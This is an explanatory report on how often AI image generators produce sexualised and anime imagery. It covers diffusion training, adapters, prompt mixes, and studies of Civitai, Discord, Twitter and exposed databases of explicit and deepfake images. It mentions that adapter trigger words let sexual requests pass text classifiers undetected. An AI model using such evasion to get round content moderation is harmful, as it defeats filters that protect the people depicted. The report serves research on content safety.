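# Sexualised anime imagery in the output of AI image generators, and what it means for choosing training data

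## How training data, prompts and posting decide what image generators produce

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. These models spread widely after August 2022, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run on an ordinary home computer. People use them for illustration, advertising and hobby art, and on some sites heavily for sexual pictures. *Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024) studied Civitai, a site where users share open models and the pictures they make with them. It found a predominant preference for explicit content in the prompts, along with a notable number of anime characters. Anime imagery means drawn pictures in the style of Japanese animation and comics, sexual or not.

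When a large share of the pictures on a site are sexual, the cause may be the images the model was trained on, the prompts users type, or the pictures they choose to publish. These causes call for different remedies, and telling them apart requires some understanding of how the models work.

### Learning from captions, drawing from noise

Training begins with a very large collection of pictures, each paired with a text. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes an open dataset of the same name, built by filtering 2.9 billion pairs, most of them from the web, down to 103.8 million. Most of the reduction came from filtering by minimum size and a predicted score for visual appeal, which cut the two largest sources from more than 2.8 billion images to roughly 91 million. Safety filters then removed about 2.5 million images, or some 2%, from a merged pool of 121.1 million. After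 removing near-copies, stock photographs and watermarked pictures, the team used four captioning programs to write new descriptions, since captions from the web often miss what a picture shows. Such curation decides which pictures a model is trained on and which words accompany them.

Most current systems are diffusion models or the closely related flow models, although some newer ones handle text and images in a single network. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the version behind the first Stable Diffusion releases. In training, one network compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, and the program adds random noise to that grid. A second network, the denoiser, receives the noisy grid, the noise level and a numerical encoding of the caption, and predicts the added noise. The program compares the prediction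 with the real noise and adjusts the denoiser's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the squared error. Because the caption helps it guess what is under the noise, the denoiser gradually learns which shapes go with which words.

To draw a picture, the program runs this process in reverse. It starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise that the denoiser predicts for the user's prompt, repeats this step many times and then expands the grid into a picture. A different random start gives a different picture, so even a single prompt produces a distribution of results.

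Programs usually strengthen the effect of the prompt as well. In the method that Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, set out, the denoiser makes one prediction with the prompt and another with an empty text, and the program combines them:

guided prediction = empty prediction + η × (prompted prediction − empty prediction)

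A larger guidance scale η makes the image follow the prompt more closely. Many interfaces also accept a negative prompt, a list of things to avoid. On Civitai, users mostly use it to list faults such as "bad anatomy" and "watermark".

### Checkpoints, fine-tuning and adapters

A checkpoint is a complete model file that can generate images by itself. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of images. Someone who wants an anime model can fine-tune a general checkpoint on captioned drawings, at a small fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch.

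An adapter is a small file that changes what a checkpoint draws. The most common type is the LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which usually adds one character, style, person or act. Training a LoRA leaves the checkpoint's weights unchanged and learns a correction to add to them. The adapted model replaces a table of weights W with W + BA, where BA is the product of two narrow tables. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and B and A are each 8 numbers wide on their narrow side, the adapter has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Users can store and share the adapter separately from the checkpoint.

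Making an adapter takes little material. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) describes adapters of real people whose makers cite as few as 20 training pictures, and a video tutorial that advertises training one in 15 minutes with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Filtering the original training set therefore limits only the original checkpoint, not what users later add to it.

### Four distributions

The images a model draws for a given prompt depend on its training images, but not in the same proportions. A service's total output also depends on the mix of prompts its users enter, which can change overnight while the model stays the same. Users choose to post only part of this output, and researchers can usually see only that part. For example, Civitai's interface gave De Rosa Palmini and colleagues access only to deliberately posted pictures, and they expected the total output to be much larger.

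Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, tested how closely the gender ratios in generated images follow those in training data. They labelled the people in LAION-400M, a web dataset of 400 million captioned images, and counted how often words such as "sailor" or "client" accompanied pictures of women or of men. They then generated 742,000 images with two early Stable Diffusion versions, using prompts that included such a word but gave no gender. A straight-line fit from the dataset counts explained about 64% of the variation in the models' gender ratios. This is a strong link, especially since these models had trained on parts of a larger sister dataset, LAION-5B. The figure for sexualisation could be different, though.

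*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) used 62 occupations to show that overall shares in a dataset can also mislead. Women appeared in 25% of the training images captioned "engineer" but only 10% of the generated ones, so the model seemed to have exaggerated the imbalance. The captions explain much of the gap. People tend to write "female" when a woman is less expected, and among training images whose "engineer" captions didn't mention gender, the share of women was also 10%. Across all the occupations, the apparent exaggeration averaged 12.57 percentage points, but it fell to 4.35 points when the comparison used only captions that resembled the prompts and had no gender words.

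In principle, the same lesson applies to sexualised pictures. A user who types "a woman" gets something like the training pictures that were captioned "a woman" and little more. If many of those pictures showed women in sexual poses that the captions left out, a plain prompt may produce such poses, even if sexual images are a small part of the dataset. Captions that describe the poses could then help, even if no images were removed, because the model would link the poses to those descriptions.

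### A formula for the sexual share

Sort the prompts that a service receives into kinds. The sexual share of its output, S, is the sum over all kinds of the share of prompts of that kind, p, times the rate at which such prompts give sexual results, r:

S = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of prompts ask for sexual images and get them 95% of the time, while the rest produce a sexual image 2% of the time. Requested sexual images then make up 4.75% of the output and unrequested ones 1.9%, for a total of 6.65%. If users also post sexual images four times as often as others, sexual images make up about 22% of what appears on the site, because 665 of every 10,000 images count four times and the other 9,335 count once.

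The 22% found on the site can't be used to estimate how much of the generated output was sexual without also measuring what users choose to post. The share would be 22% if users posted all kinds of pictures at the same rate, but below 3% if they were ten times as likely to post a sexual picture as any other.

Suppose next that the developer filters the training images and halves the unrequested rate, from 2% to 1%. Someone who asks for a knight or a landscape is then half as likely to get a sexual picture. But total sexual output falls only from 6.65% to 5.7%, because most of it was requested. To lower the total much further, the filtering would also have to make the model worse at fulfilling sexual requests. If the success rate of those requests fell from 95% to 40%, sexual output would drop to 2.95%. Filtering cannot change the 5% of prompts that ask for sexual images, and users who find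 the filtered model disappointing may add an adapter or use another generator.

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) provides measured values for the formula from a controlled experiment. The experiment used versions of the same model, each trained on about 8 million AI-generated images, of which zero to 9.6% were unsafe. "Unsafe" covered nine categories, including violence, weapons and self-harm. Nudity and sexual content responded most strongly to the share of unsafe images in the training data. Each version generated 10,000 images, from 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 that sought unsafe results. The last column of the table applies the formula to the opposite mix, with nine harmless prompts out of ten.

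| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe results, harmless prompts | Unsafe results, unsafe-seeking prompts | Unsafe output in the test | Unsafe output if 90% of prompts were harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% | 2.9% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% | 3.7% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% | 3.4% |

The mix of prompts affects the total more than the training data does. Going from the dirtiest training set to the cleanest lowers the test figure by about ten points, while keeping the cleanest model and changing the mix of prompts lowers it by almost fourteen. Harmless prompts gave about 1% unsafe results at every level, which is within the classifier's error. That error also explains the slight dip at the bottom of the last column. A few subjects could still have a much higher rate than the average over 1,000 harmless prompts, so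 the experiment does not rule out the caption problem described above.

Prompts seeking unsafe images still produced them at a rate well above zero when the training set contained no flagged images. Across the whole test, 13.6% of output was unsafe even after the removal of every image that any of four classifiers had flagged. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the remaining unsafe output to the model's ability to combine things it learned from separately harmless pictures. Later training reversed part of the benefit. When they fine-tuned the cleanest model on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers had passed as safe, its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, perhaps because the model had become better at drawing.

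### NSFW, sexualised and anime

Studies that measure "sexual" content do not all measure the same property. NSFW ("not safe for work") is a label for sexual or other adult material, and platforms and classifiers set different thresholds for it. Some detectors look only for exposed body parts, while others include violence and horror, as *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) points out. A sexualised image presents a person or character mainly as an object of sexual interest, with or without nudity. Anime is a drawing style, not a type of content.

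Many viewers would not call a nude painting in a museum sexualised, and people disagree about whether it is NSFW. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, ran three NSFW classifiers on the same 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt. The classifiers flagged 8.0%, 35.8% and 7.4% of them as unsafe, and only 81 pictures were flagged by all three. Riccio and colleagues counted every flag as a mistake because they assumed that artistic nudity should pass. A school might reasonably want its web filter to block such pictures. Image generators often block requests for artistic nudity, according to *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024).

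The opposite case is an adult swordswoman in full armour, drawn from a low angle, with the armour moulded to her breasts and hips and her face half out of the frame. She shows hardly any skin and may pass every nudity detector, yet the picture is plainly sexualised. Measuring skin does not solve this. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses an NSFW classifier with four levels, from neutral to high, and separately computes the fraction of a visible person that is bare skin:

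skin exposure = body skin ÷ (body skin + face + clothing + hair)

The numerator excludes bare skin on the face, so that a portrait is not mistaken for a nude. Measuring skin separately is useful because a picture can show a good deal of it without being pornographic. But a competitive swimmer would score high on this measure and the swordswoman close to zero. Sexualisation depends on pose, framing and emphasis, which a person has to judge.

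Anime need not be NSFW or sexualised; a Japanese children's cartoon is neither. Counting the anime pictures on a site therefore doesn't show how many are sexual, and banning anime would remove children's cartoons along with pornography. The style is also hard to define precisely, since many Western cartoons borrow its large eyes and flat colours.

To measure how many images in a collection are sexual, researchers can score each one with a classifier and count those above a chosen threshold. *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) used a classifier with five classes: drawing, hentai (pornographic drawings in anime style), neutral, sexual and porn. It added up the probabilities for hentai, sexual and porn and treated a sum above 0.5 as NSFW. An image with 0.45 for drawing, 0.30 for hentai, 0.15 for sexual and 0.10 for porn would therefore count as NSFW, even though drawing was the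 most likely single class. The scheme separates harmless drawings from sexual ones, which matters a great deal for anime, but the drawing class doesn't distinguish anime from other styles. The paper scored prompts separately with a text classifier, so a prompt and the image it produced could be rated differently.

Choosing a filter's threshold is a policy decision. Aubin and colleagues discarded an image if any one of three detectors flagged it, accepting that they would remove some images needlessly in order to miss fewer. Just above one detector's cut-off, they found mostly mild or even safe images, in which the nudity was typically in sculptures and paintings. Classifiers also make plain errors. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), three classifiers agreed with human labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the same 400 generated images.

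Platform ratings are the other common source of figures. A site rates each posted picture, on Civitai from PG to XXX, and researchers report the share above a chosen level. That share covers only posted images and depends on the site's rules as well as its pictures, so two sites with identical galleries could report quite different NSFW shares. Readers could not tell from either share how many of the pictures were sexualised or how many were anime.

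## General-purpose services: Discord, Midjourney, Twitter and ChatGPT

Civitai attracts people who want to run and alter open models. Findings differ for services with a broader audience, but the best-documented records date from 2021 to 2023, when the models were much weaker and had far fewer users.

### Two collections from Discord

Wang and colleagues built DiffusionDB by downloading 14 million images from the official Stable Diffusion server on Discord, a chat service. Users made the images in August 2022 by typing 1.8 million distinct prompts into public channels, where a bot replied with the results. They didn't have to choose which images to publish, so the collection comes closer to a service's total output than most. But the server banned NSFW images, a built-in filter blurred those it detected, and moderators removed others. The users had access to the model before its public release,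 and Wang and colleagues suppose that most were AI art enthusiasts.

The paper calls the share of images flagged as NSFW "small" and gives no number, but its accuracy test allows a rough estimate. The team hand-labelled a sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged images, in which the detector had caught 97.2% of the NSFW ones. Unflagged images are far more common in the full collection, so each miss in the sample stands for many more. After the team weighted the misses accordingly, the catch rate fell to 30.4%. The weight that produces this drop is

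(1/0.304 − 1) ÷ (1/0.972 − 1) ≈ 80

If there were about 80 unflagged images for every flagged one, the detector flagged roughly 1.2% of the collection.

Only 31.5% of the flagged images were really NSFW, but the false alarms and the misses almost cancel out. Of every 1,000 flagged images, 315 were NSFW. These made up 30.4% of all NSFW images, so the total was about 1,040. The true share of NSFW images is therefore also a little over 1%. This estimate is rough because it depends on a small number of missed images in the sample.

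By the same calculation, about 4.5% of the prompts are NSFW, several times the share among images. The filter and the moderators may have blocked many of the resulting images. But the text detector also detects abusive language, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Some prompts put female celebrities in sexual situations.

Midjourney, a commercial image generator, also ran on Discord in its early years. *JourneyDB* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collected 4.69 million pictures from its public channel. The bot offered several versions of each picture and users chose which one to enlarge, so their taste had already shaped the collection. The dataset's four benchmarks test recovering a prompt from its picture, finding pictures in a similar style, writing captions and answering questions, and none measures sexual content.

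Even a direct count would partly reflect Midjourney's moderation. *JourneyBench* (2024), another dataset of Midjourney pictures, lists the platform's filtering as the first of several steps that kept offensive material out. A low share of sexual pictures in such a dataset could mean that users rarely asked for them or that Midjourney blocked most of them.

### Ten clusters of pictures from Twitter

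Twitter, now X, allowed adult content and carried pictures from many models. *TWIGMA* (Chen and Zou, 2023) covers AI images posted there from January 2021 to March 2023. Chen and Zou started with hashtags such as #dalle, #stablediffusion and #aiart, added others that often appeared alongside them, and judged each candidate by the first 20 tweets it returned. The final 19 hashtags yielded about 2.2 million tweets, of which some 1.3 million had pictures that could still be downloaded. Removing duplicates left 805,650 images.

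To find out what the pictures showed, Chen and Zou used CLIP, a model that turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. They then sorted the images into ten groups using k-means, which repeatedly assigns each image to the nearest of ten centres and moves each centre to the average of its images, until the groups settle. They chose ten because the images varied about as much as those in ArtBench, a collection of paintings and prints in ten styles. Other numbers of groups gave similar results. Finally, they used a program to caption the images and took each group's theme from the most frequent words in its captions.

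Clusters 5 and 8 were mostly NSFW pictures. Clusters 8 and 9 steadily grew as a share of the images over the period, while clusters 1, 3 and 4 shrank. Over the same period, users shared more anime and elaborate portraits of people, and fewer pictures of animals and natural scenes.

The sexual share of the images could be more or less than the fifth that two clusters out of ten might suggest, because k-means clusters can differ greatly in size and sexual pictures can also fall into clusters with other themes. Chen and Zou also ran an NSFW detector and found many likely NSFW images, but they show its scores only as a plot and give no overall percentage. It is unclear why cluster 8 grew. Existing users may have changed their habits, new users may have joined, or better models may have made such pictures worth posting.

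Four volunteers checked the themes. They wrote keywords for ten random images from each cluster, 100 in all, and sorted the images into groups without seeing the computer's clusters. Their keywords largely agreed with the captions. They found clusters 5 and 8 hard to tell apart because both consisted mainly of explicit pictures of women. Although the check can confirm that the clusters exist, it is too small to estimate what fraction of cluster 5 or 8 was sexual.

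### The anime peak

Chen and Zou also plotted samples from TWIGMA and DiffusionDB on a two-dimensional map that places similar images close together. The two collections overlapped substantially, but TWIGMA had one dense cluster that was missing from DiffusionDB. The images in it were mainly in particular styles, such as anime, and were often NSFW.

The Discord server's ban on NSFW images probably contributed to this difference, but the collections differ in other ways too. DiffusionDB covers one early version of Stable Diffusion during a single month. TWIGMA continues until March 2023, by which time hobbyists had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on anime drawings and shared the results. People on Twitter also chose what to post, while the Discord bot displayed everything it made. The peak shows that sexual anime pictures were common enough on Twitter to form a visible group. It remains unclear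 how much of the difference came from the rules, the models or people's choices about what to post.

Likes follow the same pattern, but less clearly than the raw averages suggest. For each TWIGMA image, Chen and Zou found the five most similar pictures in ArtBench and in LAION, then divided the images into fifths by similarity. The fifth least similar to ArtBench received 31.9 likes on average, against 24.1 for the most similar fifth. For LAION, the figures were 30.1 and 23.8. When accounts were grouped into three bands by follower numbers, the least similar images still received 19% more likes in the ArtBench comparison and 10% more in the LAION one. Many of the highly liked images that were unlike the human pictures were anime-style and NSFW.

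ArtBench consists of established art genres, with little modern illustration, so an anime drawing will look unlike the images in it even if it closely resembles thousands of drawings made by people. Chen and Zou recommend adding illustration and anime to later comparisons. The result doesn't show that viewers reward originality, and it doesn't separately estimate how many likes an image gains from being sexual or from being anime.

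The sample also leaves out AI pictures posted without one of the 19 hashtags, and it may include some photographs or screenshots. Around 10% of the images were no longer available because the tweets had been deleted or removed. If Twitter's moderators took down explicit pictures more often than others, the sample understates their share, but nobody knows what the missing images showed.

*Stylebreeder* (Zheng, Simsar and colleagues, 2024) collects 6.8 million images that about 95,000 users made on Artbreeder, a website for making and altering pictures, between July 2022 and May 2024. It too reports a substantial amount of potentially NSFW content and plots the scores without giving an overall percentage. For comparison, it reuses Chen and Zou's plots of the older datasets, so the agreement between the two papers is less independent than it looks.

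The artists named most often in their prompts include Ilya Kuvshinov, a Russian illustrator known for anime-style portraits of women, whose name appears in 208,000 prompts. The users who named him evidently liked his style, but his name alone is not enough to show whether they wanted sexual pictures.

### The Studio Ghibli fashion

A much larger audience quickly took up an anime style after OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT on 25 March 2025. Users began turning family photographs, pets and well-known internet jokes into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *My Neighbour Totoro* and *Spirited Away*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a portrait in this style his profile picture. The company temporarily limited how many images people could make. In early April Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, said that more than 130 million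 users had made over 700 million images in the first week or so.

Lightcap did not say how many of these were in the Ghibli style. Almost all the pictures that filled social media were innocuous, and the service refused requests for explicit sexual images. Many people had turned to anime imagery with no visible shift towards sexual content.

The refusals limit what we can learn about demand from the episode. In the formula for the sexual share of a service's output, they push the success rate of sexual requests towards zero, so the output stays mostly non-sexual however many people ask. A count of refused prompts would show what users wanted, but OpenAI has not published one. Many users also started from their own photographs, and a family wedding photograph usually leads to a harmless drawing whatever the style.

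Still, the episode rules out one simple explanation of the TWIGMA peak, that most people who want anime want pornography. A ban on anime would have deprived ChatGPT's users of a popular and harmless pastime.

### Images that nobody chose to post

Security researchers sometimes find a generator's files on an unprotected server. These files aren't limited to what users chose to publish. In March 2025 Jeremiah Fowler reported finding a database from GenNomis, a South Korean service, with 93,485 images and text files of the prompts behind them. The Daily Dot reported that nearly all the files he viewed were explicit. They included what looked like photographs of real people, probably uploaded so that users could put the faces on generated nude bodies.

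Fowler was describing only the files he looked at. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Exposed AI Deepfake Database Raises Human Rights Concerns* (2025) turned his statement into "over 90,000 AI-generated explicit images", as though someone had checked the entire database. Nobody has published a random sample or a count from it.

A second, larger case followed in December 2025. *Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images* (Fowler, 2025) describes 1,099,985 image and video files belonging to an app called MagicEdit. Nearly everything in a limited sample was pornographic. The sample again included face-swapped pictures and apparently unaltered photographs of real people, so not every file came from a text prompt. MagicEdit offered anime, realistic, cartoon, fine art and abstract styles, but Fowler doesn't report how often people used each one.

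Both services attracted people who wanted sexual material. GenNomis promised unrestricted images and face-swapping, according to Hackread's *AI Image Site GenNomis Exposed 47GB of Underage Deepfakes*, and MagicEdit's App Store listing warned adults to expect nudity. In April 2026, a breach of an openly sexual service exposed prompts and links to images. Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach* describes the service as an "AI girlfriend" platform and puts the number of affected users at over 100,000. These cases show that people make sexual pictures in private as well as for an audience, which galleries of posted images can't establish. They are weak evidence about people who use other generators.

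A leak from a more general app would be more informative. TechRadar's *Top Android AI photo and video editor* reports that one such app exposed 8.27 million media files, including about 2 million private photographs and videos uploaded by users. The report focuses on privacy and doesn't give the share of files that were sexual. Using only leaks that made news for their pornography would produce a very high average sexual share, since a leak full of landscapes rarely gets such coverage.

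### How far any of this generalises

None of these collections shows what share of all AI-generated images is sexual. DiffusionDB comes closest to covering one service's full output, and it supports an estimate of roughly 1% for a moderated public server in August 2022. TWIGMA, which covers several models, indicates that sexual pictures, many of them anime, were a distinct and growing part of what people posted on Twitter under AI hashtags. The leaks are evidence only about the services that leaked.

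Any overall share would depend mostly on the largest services, which publish the least data. In the first week or so of ChatGPT's new image generator, users made 50 times as many images as DiffusionDB contains and nearly 900 times as many as TWIGMA. Even a mostly pornographic site may account for only a small part of all AI-generated images. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that the NSFW share on Civitai rose from 41% to 80% in two years. Users posted just over 40 million images there in that time, though they surely generated many more.

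Not all large services have strict rules, and around the turn of 2026 users of the chatbot Grok made many sexualised pictures of real people. A credible general estimate of how common sexualised anime imagery is would need random samples of private output from several large services, including prompts and refusals, with separate labels for sexual content and anime style.

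## Civitai: what people make and post with open models

Researchers can count what people post on Civitai because the site shows anyone the rating, tags and creator of every public picture, and often the prompt as well. Most large image services keep their users' pictures and prompts private. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that Civitai had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month by November 2024. Very few visitors post pictures. *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) counted 52,546 people who had posted one by mid-December 2023, when the site drew about 10 million visitors a month.

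### Ratings, Buzz and bounties

Civitai users upload checkpoints, adapters and pictures. A picture's page can list the prompt, checkpoint and adapters used to make it, so visitors can download the same files and make similar ones. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* reports that the site had roughly 232,000 models and tools by January 2025, of which 94% were adapters and 4% were checkpoints.

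People can also generate pictures on the site, paying with a virtual currency called Buzz, which sold at 1,000 to the dollar. They use Buzz to tip one another and to post bounties, which are paid requests for a picture or model that other users compete to fulfil.

Civitai rates each picture on a five-step scale loosely based on film ratings, using Amazon's image-recognition service, other classifiers and human reviewers.

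| Rating | What it covers |
|---|---|
| PG | Safe for work |
| PG-13 | Revealing clothing, violence, light gore |
| R | Some nudity, mature subjects, bloody violence or killing |
| X | Explicit nudity, or objects and places associated with sex |
| XXX | Openly sexual pictures, or extremely disturbing ones |

Either a bikini or a sword fight can move a picture from PG to PG-13, so the rating scale reflects violence as well as sexual content. The share of pictures counted as NSFW depends heavily on which rating a researcher chooses as the cut-off.

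### Four studies, three thresholds

Wei and colleagues collected data on all the site's models and pictures up to 15 December 2023 and counted tags. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues covered the seven months from October 2023 and used the site's ratings. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, who also worked on that study, extended the count to two full years in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. Ghosh and colleagues studied bounties, rating each request by its most explicit example picture.

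| Study | Material | What counts as NSFW | NSFW share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 2.74 million images, 87,042 models | Any of 61 tags, such as "nudity" or "sexy attire" | 72% of images |
| De Rosa Palmini and colleagues | 6.55 million images | Rating above PG | 55%, rising to 73% |
| Wagner and Cetinic | 40.6 million images, 231,252 models | Rating above PG | 41%, rising to 80% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 4,847 paid requests | Example picture rated R or higher | 43% of requests |

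De Rosa Palmini and colleagues must have counted everything above PG, although they describe their threshold as "above PG13". Their monthly shares match those of Wagner and Cetinic, who count everything above PG, to within a quarter of a percentage point. The well-known 80% therefore includes PG-13 pictures, some of which are violent rather than sexual. The monthly table combines all four levels above PG, so readers can't subtract the PG-13 pictures.

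The same table shows that the rise was very uneven. The 41% comes from January 2023, when users posted only 26,789 pictures. The share was 51% in February and stayed near half until September. It then climbed from 55% in October 2023 to 80% in June 2024, and stayed between 79% and 81% for the rest of the year. If the series had started one month later, it would have shown a rise from 51% to 80% instead of a near doubling.

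Between December 2023 and December 2024, the monthly number of PG pictures nearly quadrupled, from about 291,000 to 1.13 million, while the number rated above PG grew twelvefold, from 370,000 to 4.4 million.

The bounty study uses a stricter threshold and measures what people were willing to pay for. Its NSFW share rises from 43% to 48% when requests that ask for NSFW material only in their text are included. By September 2024, more than half of each week's requests were NSFW. To check the site's ratings, Ghosh and colleagues also ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the example pictures. It flagged sexual content in 1,092 of the 4,704 requests that had pictures, or 23%. The tool agreed better with the site's ratings when the researchers treated R-rated pictures as safe, which suggests that many of these are mild by OpenAI's standards.

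### Why one dataset gives 72%, 27% and 10%

Wei and colleagues' paper contains several NSFW figures that look incompatible at first sight. They measure different things.

| What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Images with an NSFW-related tag | 72.05% |
| Prompts that a text classifier flags as NSFW | 27.24% |
| Models with an NSFW-related tag | 16.97% |
| Images made with models labelled NSFW | 9.54% |
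| Models labelled NSFW | 8.75% |

The 72% comes from the loosest measure of NSFW content. The team took the 500 most common image tags, some added by users and some by Amazon's software, used ChatGPT to sort them into themes, and corrected the results by hand. The NSFW theme includes "breasts" and "sexy attire", so a picture of a clothed woman in a low-cut dress can count. This measure is looser even than counting every picture the site itself rated above PG, which gives only about 53% of those posted up to the end of 2023 (calculated from Wagner and Cetinic's monthly counts).

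The 27% comes from another OpenAI moderation tool, which scores the wording of a prompt from 0 to 1 and flags anything above 0.53. Prompts were available for only 56% of the images. Civitai prompts averaged 0.286, compared with 0.007 for Midjourney prompts and 0.005 for prompts from the Stable Diffusion Discord server. The gap is large, but the rules on those two services would have discouraged people from typing high-scoring prompts.

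The 9.54% depends on whether a model is labelled NSFW. One sentence in the paper appears to swap this figure with the 5.46% for models of real people, but the paper's averages show that 9.54% is the NSFW figure, because 7,614 NSFW models with about 36 images each come to far more than 5.46% of the total. Few models carry the label because many sexual pictures come from general-purpose checkpoints.

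Wei and colleagues found that 88.4% of NSFW images came from models without the NSFW label. Of these images, 41.91% had an explicit prompt. Multiplying the two percentages gives 37.05%, the share that the paper's summary highlights. It is easy to misread this 37% as the total share from unlabelled models, which is more than twice as large. NSFW images actually fall into three groups:

- 11.6% came from models labelled NSFW.
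- 37.05% came from unlabelled models with an explicit prompt.
- 51.35% came from unlabelled models without a prompt that the classifier flagged.

These shares seem to cover only images with a recorded prompt. Otherwise the middle group alone would contain more images than there are flagged prompts in the dataset.

The last group is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Some of its pictures are probably mild and count as NSFW only because the threshold is low. For others, the user may have requested sexual content by choosing an adapter. Many adapters respond to a trigger word, which the user types to activate the character or act that the adapter has learned. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a study unrelated to the MONET dataset, examined 23,947 models advertised for uses that the main model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict. It found trigger words for 77% of them, and many of these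 words had little to do with what the model draws. A text classifier would not flag a prompt that used such a word in place of a sexual description. Some popular checkpoints also produce sexual pictures from plain prompts, so some pictures in the group may contain sexual content that nobody requested.

The 27% is therefore a poor measure of demand. It leaves out people who showed what they wanted by their choice of model, and it covers only pictures that someone decided to post. In the formula for the sexual share of a service's output, the request has to include the checkpoint and adapters as well as the prompt. The 72% isn't a measure of demand either, because it mixes deliberate requests with suggestive clothing and unrequested results. The figures also show that a model's label is a poor guide to its use. If Civitai had removed every model labelled NSFW, the models used to make 88% of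 the NSFW images would have remained.

People who make models are less likely to produce NSFW content than people who make pictures. Among users with at least three models, more than 58% had made no NSFW models or models of real people. Among those with at least three pictures, 95% had posted at least one NSFW picture, and 30% had posted only NSFW pictures.

### What users type

De Rosa Palmini and colleagues looked at the wording of 6.1 million prompts. They split each prompt at its commas, kept the roughly 19,000 short phrases that occurred at least 500 times, and used software to group phrases with similar meanings into about 100 topics. People, especially women, were the main subject, and large groups of phrases described body parts, nudity and seductive poses. Anime characters were common, as were terms for camera lenses, film settings and lighting.

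The method shows which subjects users describe in detail, but not how many prompts are about each one. A subject with 200 common phrases takes up more of the map than one with five, even if people use the five more often. The number supporting the paper's conclusion about explicit content comes from the ratings.

The most common phrases are "masterpiece" and "best quality", followed by "solo", a phrase for looking at the viewer, and "long hair". "Large breasts" is also in the top 15, with about the same frequency as "photorealistic". "Realistic" is more common than either, which shows that many users wanted images that looked like photographs. "Anime" isn't in the top 15, but many users may still have wanted it, because someone using an anime checkpoint doesn't need to type the word.

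### Six female figures for each male one

Wagner and Cetinic used a program to estimate the age and gender of the people in a sample of 40,636 images, about one in a thousand. It detected 29,073 people, with 6.24 female figures for each male one. The average estimated age was about 24 for female figures and 31 for male ones.

The 6.24 ratio of women to men is a plain average of 24 monthly ratios, so the 26 sampled images from January 2023 count as much as the 5,139 from December 2024. In the last nine months of 2024, which account for most of the sample, the ratio ranged from 5.6 to 6.8. Women outnumbered men by a wide margin in every month, so the exact average hardly matters.

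Most images were rated above PG, whether they showed female figures (85%) or male figures (74%), though male figures were much rarer. Some of this gap may be an error, because NSFW classifiers are more likely to wrongly flag pictures of women. The program was also built for photographs of real people, so its estimates are less reliable for drawn characters, whose proportions are often unrealistic.

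Model tags show a sharper contrast, and they don't depend on software to infer anyone's gender. Creators tagged 29% of models "woman", and 21% of those were also tagged "sexy", compared with 1.3% of adapters tagged "man".

### Is most of it sexualised anime?

None of the four studies directly measures how often Civitai's content is both NSFW and anime. People often describe the site as full of sexualised anime, usually citing Wagner and Cetinic's findings that 80% of images are NSFW and 32% of models have the tag "anime". Those figures don't show how much the two categories overlap.

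Suppose for a moment that 32% of the images, too, were anime. If every one of them were NSFW, the overlap would be 32%. At the other extreme, as many anime images as possible would be among the 20% that are not NSFW, leaving at least 12% that must be both:

80% + 32% − 100% = 12%

NSFW anime would then make up between 12% and 32% of the images, well short of most.

However, the 32% counts models, not images. One anime checkpoint may produce a million pictures while a hundred landscape adapters go almost unused. If the anime share of images is A, the share that is both anime and NSFW is at least A minus 20 percentage points (or zero, if A is below 20%) and at most A or 80%, whichever is smaller. NSFW anime could be the majority of images only if more than half of all images were anime, and would have to be if more than 70% were.

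Wei and colleagues' data allow a better estimate for 2023. One of their themes covers virtual characters and entertainment, with tags such as "anime", "comics", "cosplay" and "manga", and 55.20% of images belonged to it. The paper also gives the correlation between this theme and the NSFW theme, a phi coefficient of 0.13. Phi is 0 when two labels are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. With p and q as the shares of the two themes, the share with both is

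pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)) = 0.398 + 0.029 ≈ 0.43

About 43% of the images belonged to both themes. Since "anime" is only one of the tags in the wider theme, at most that share were tagged both NSFW and anime. The tags may have missed some anime pictures, but the NSFW tags also cover suggestive clothing. On this evidence, sexualised anime was common on Civitai in 2023 but did not make up most of the images.

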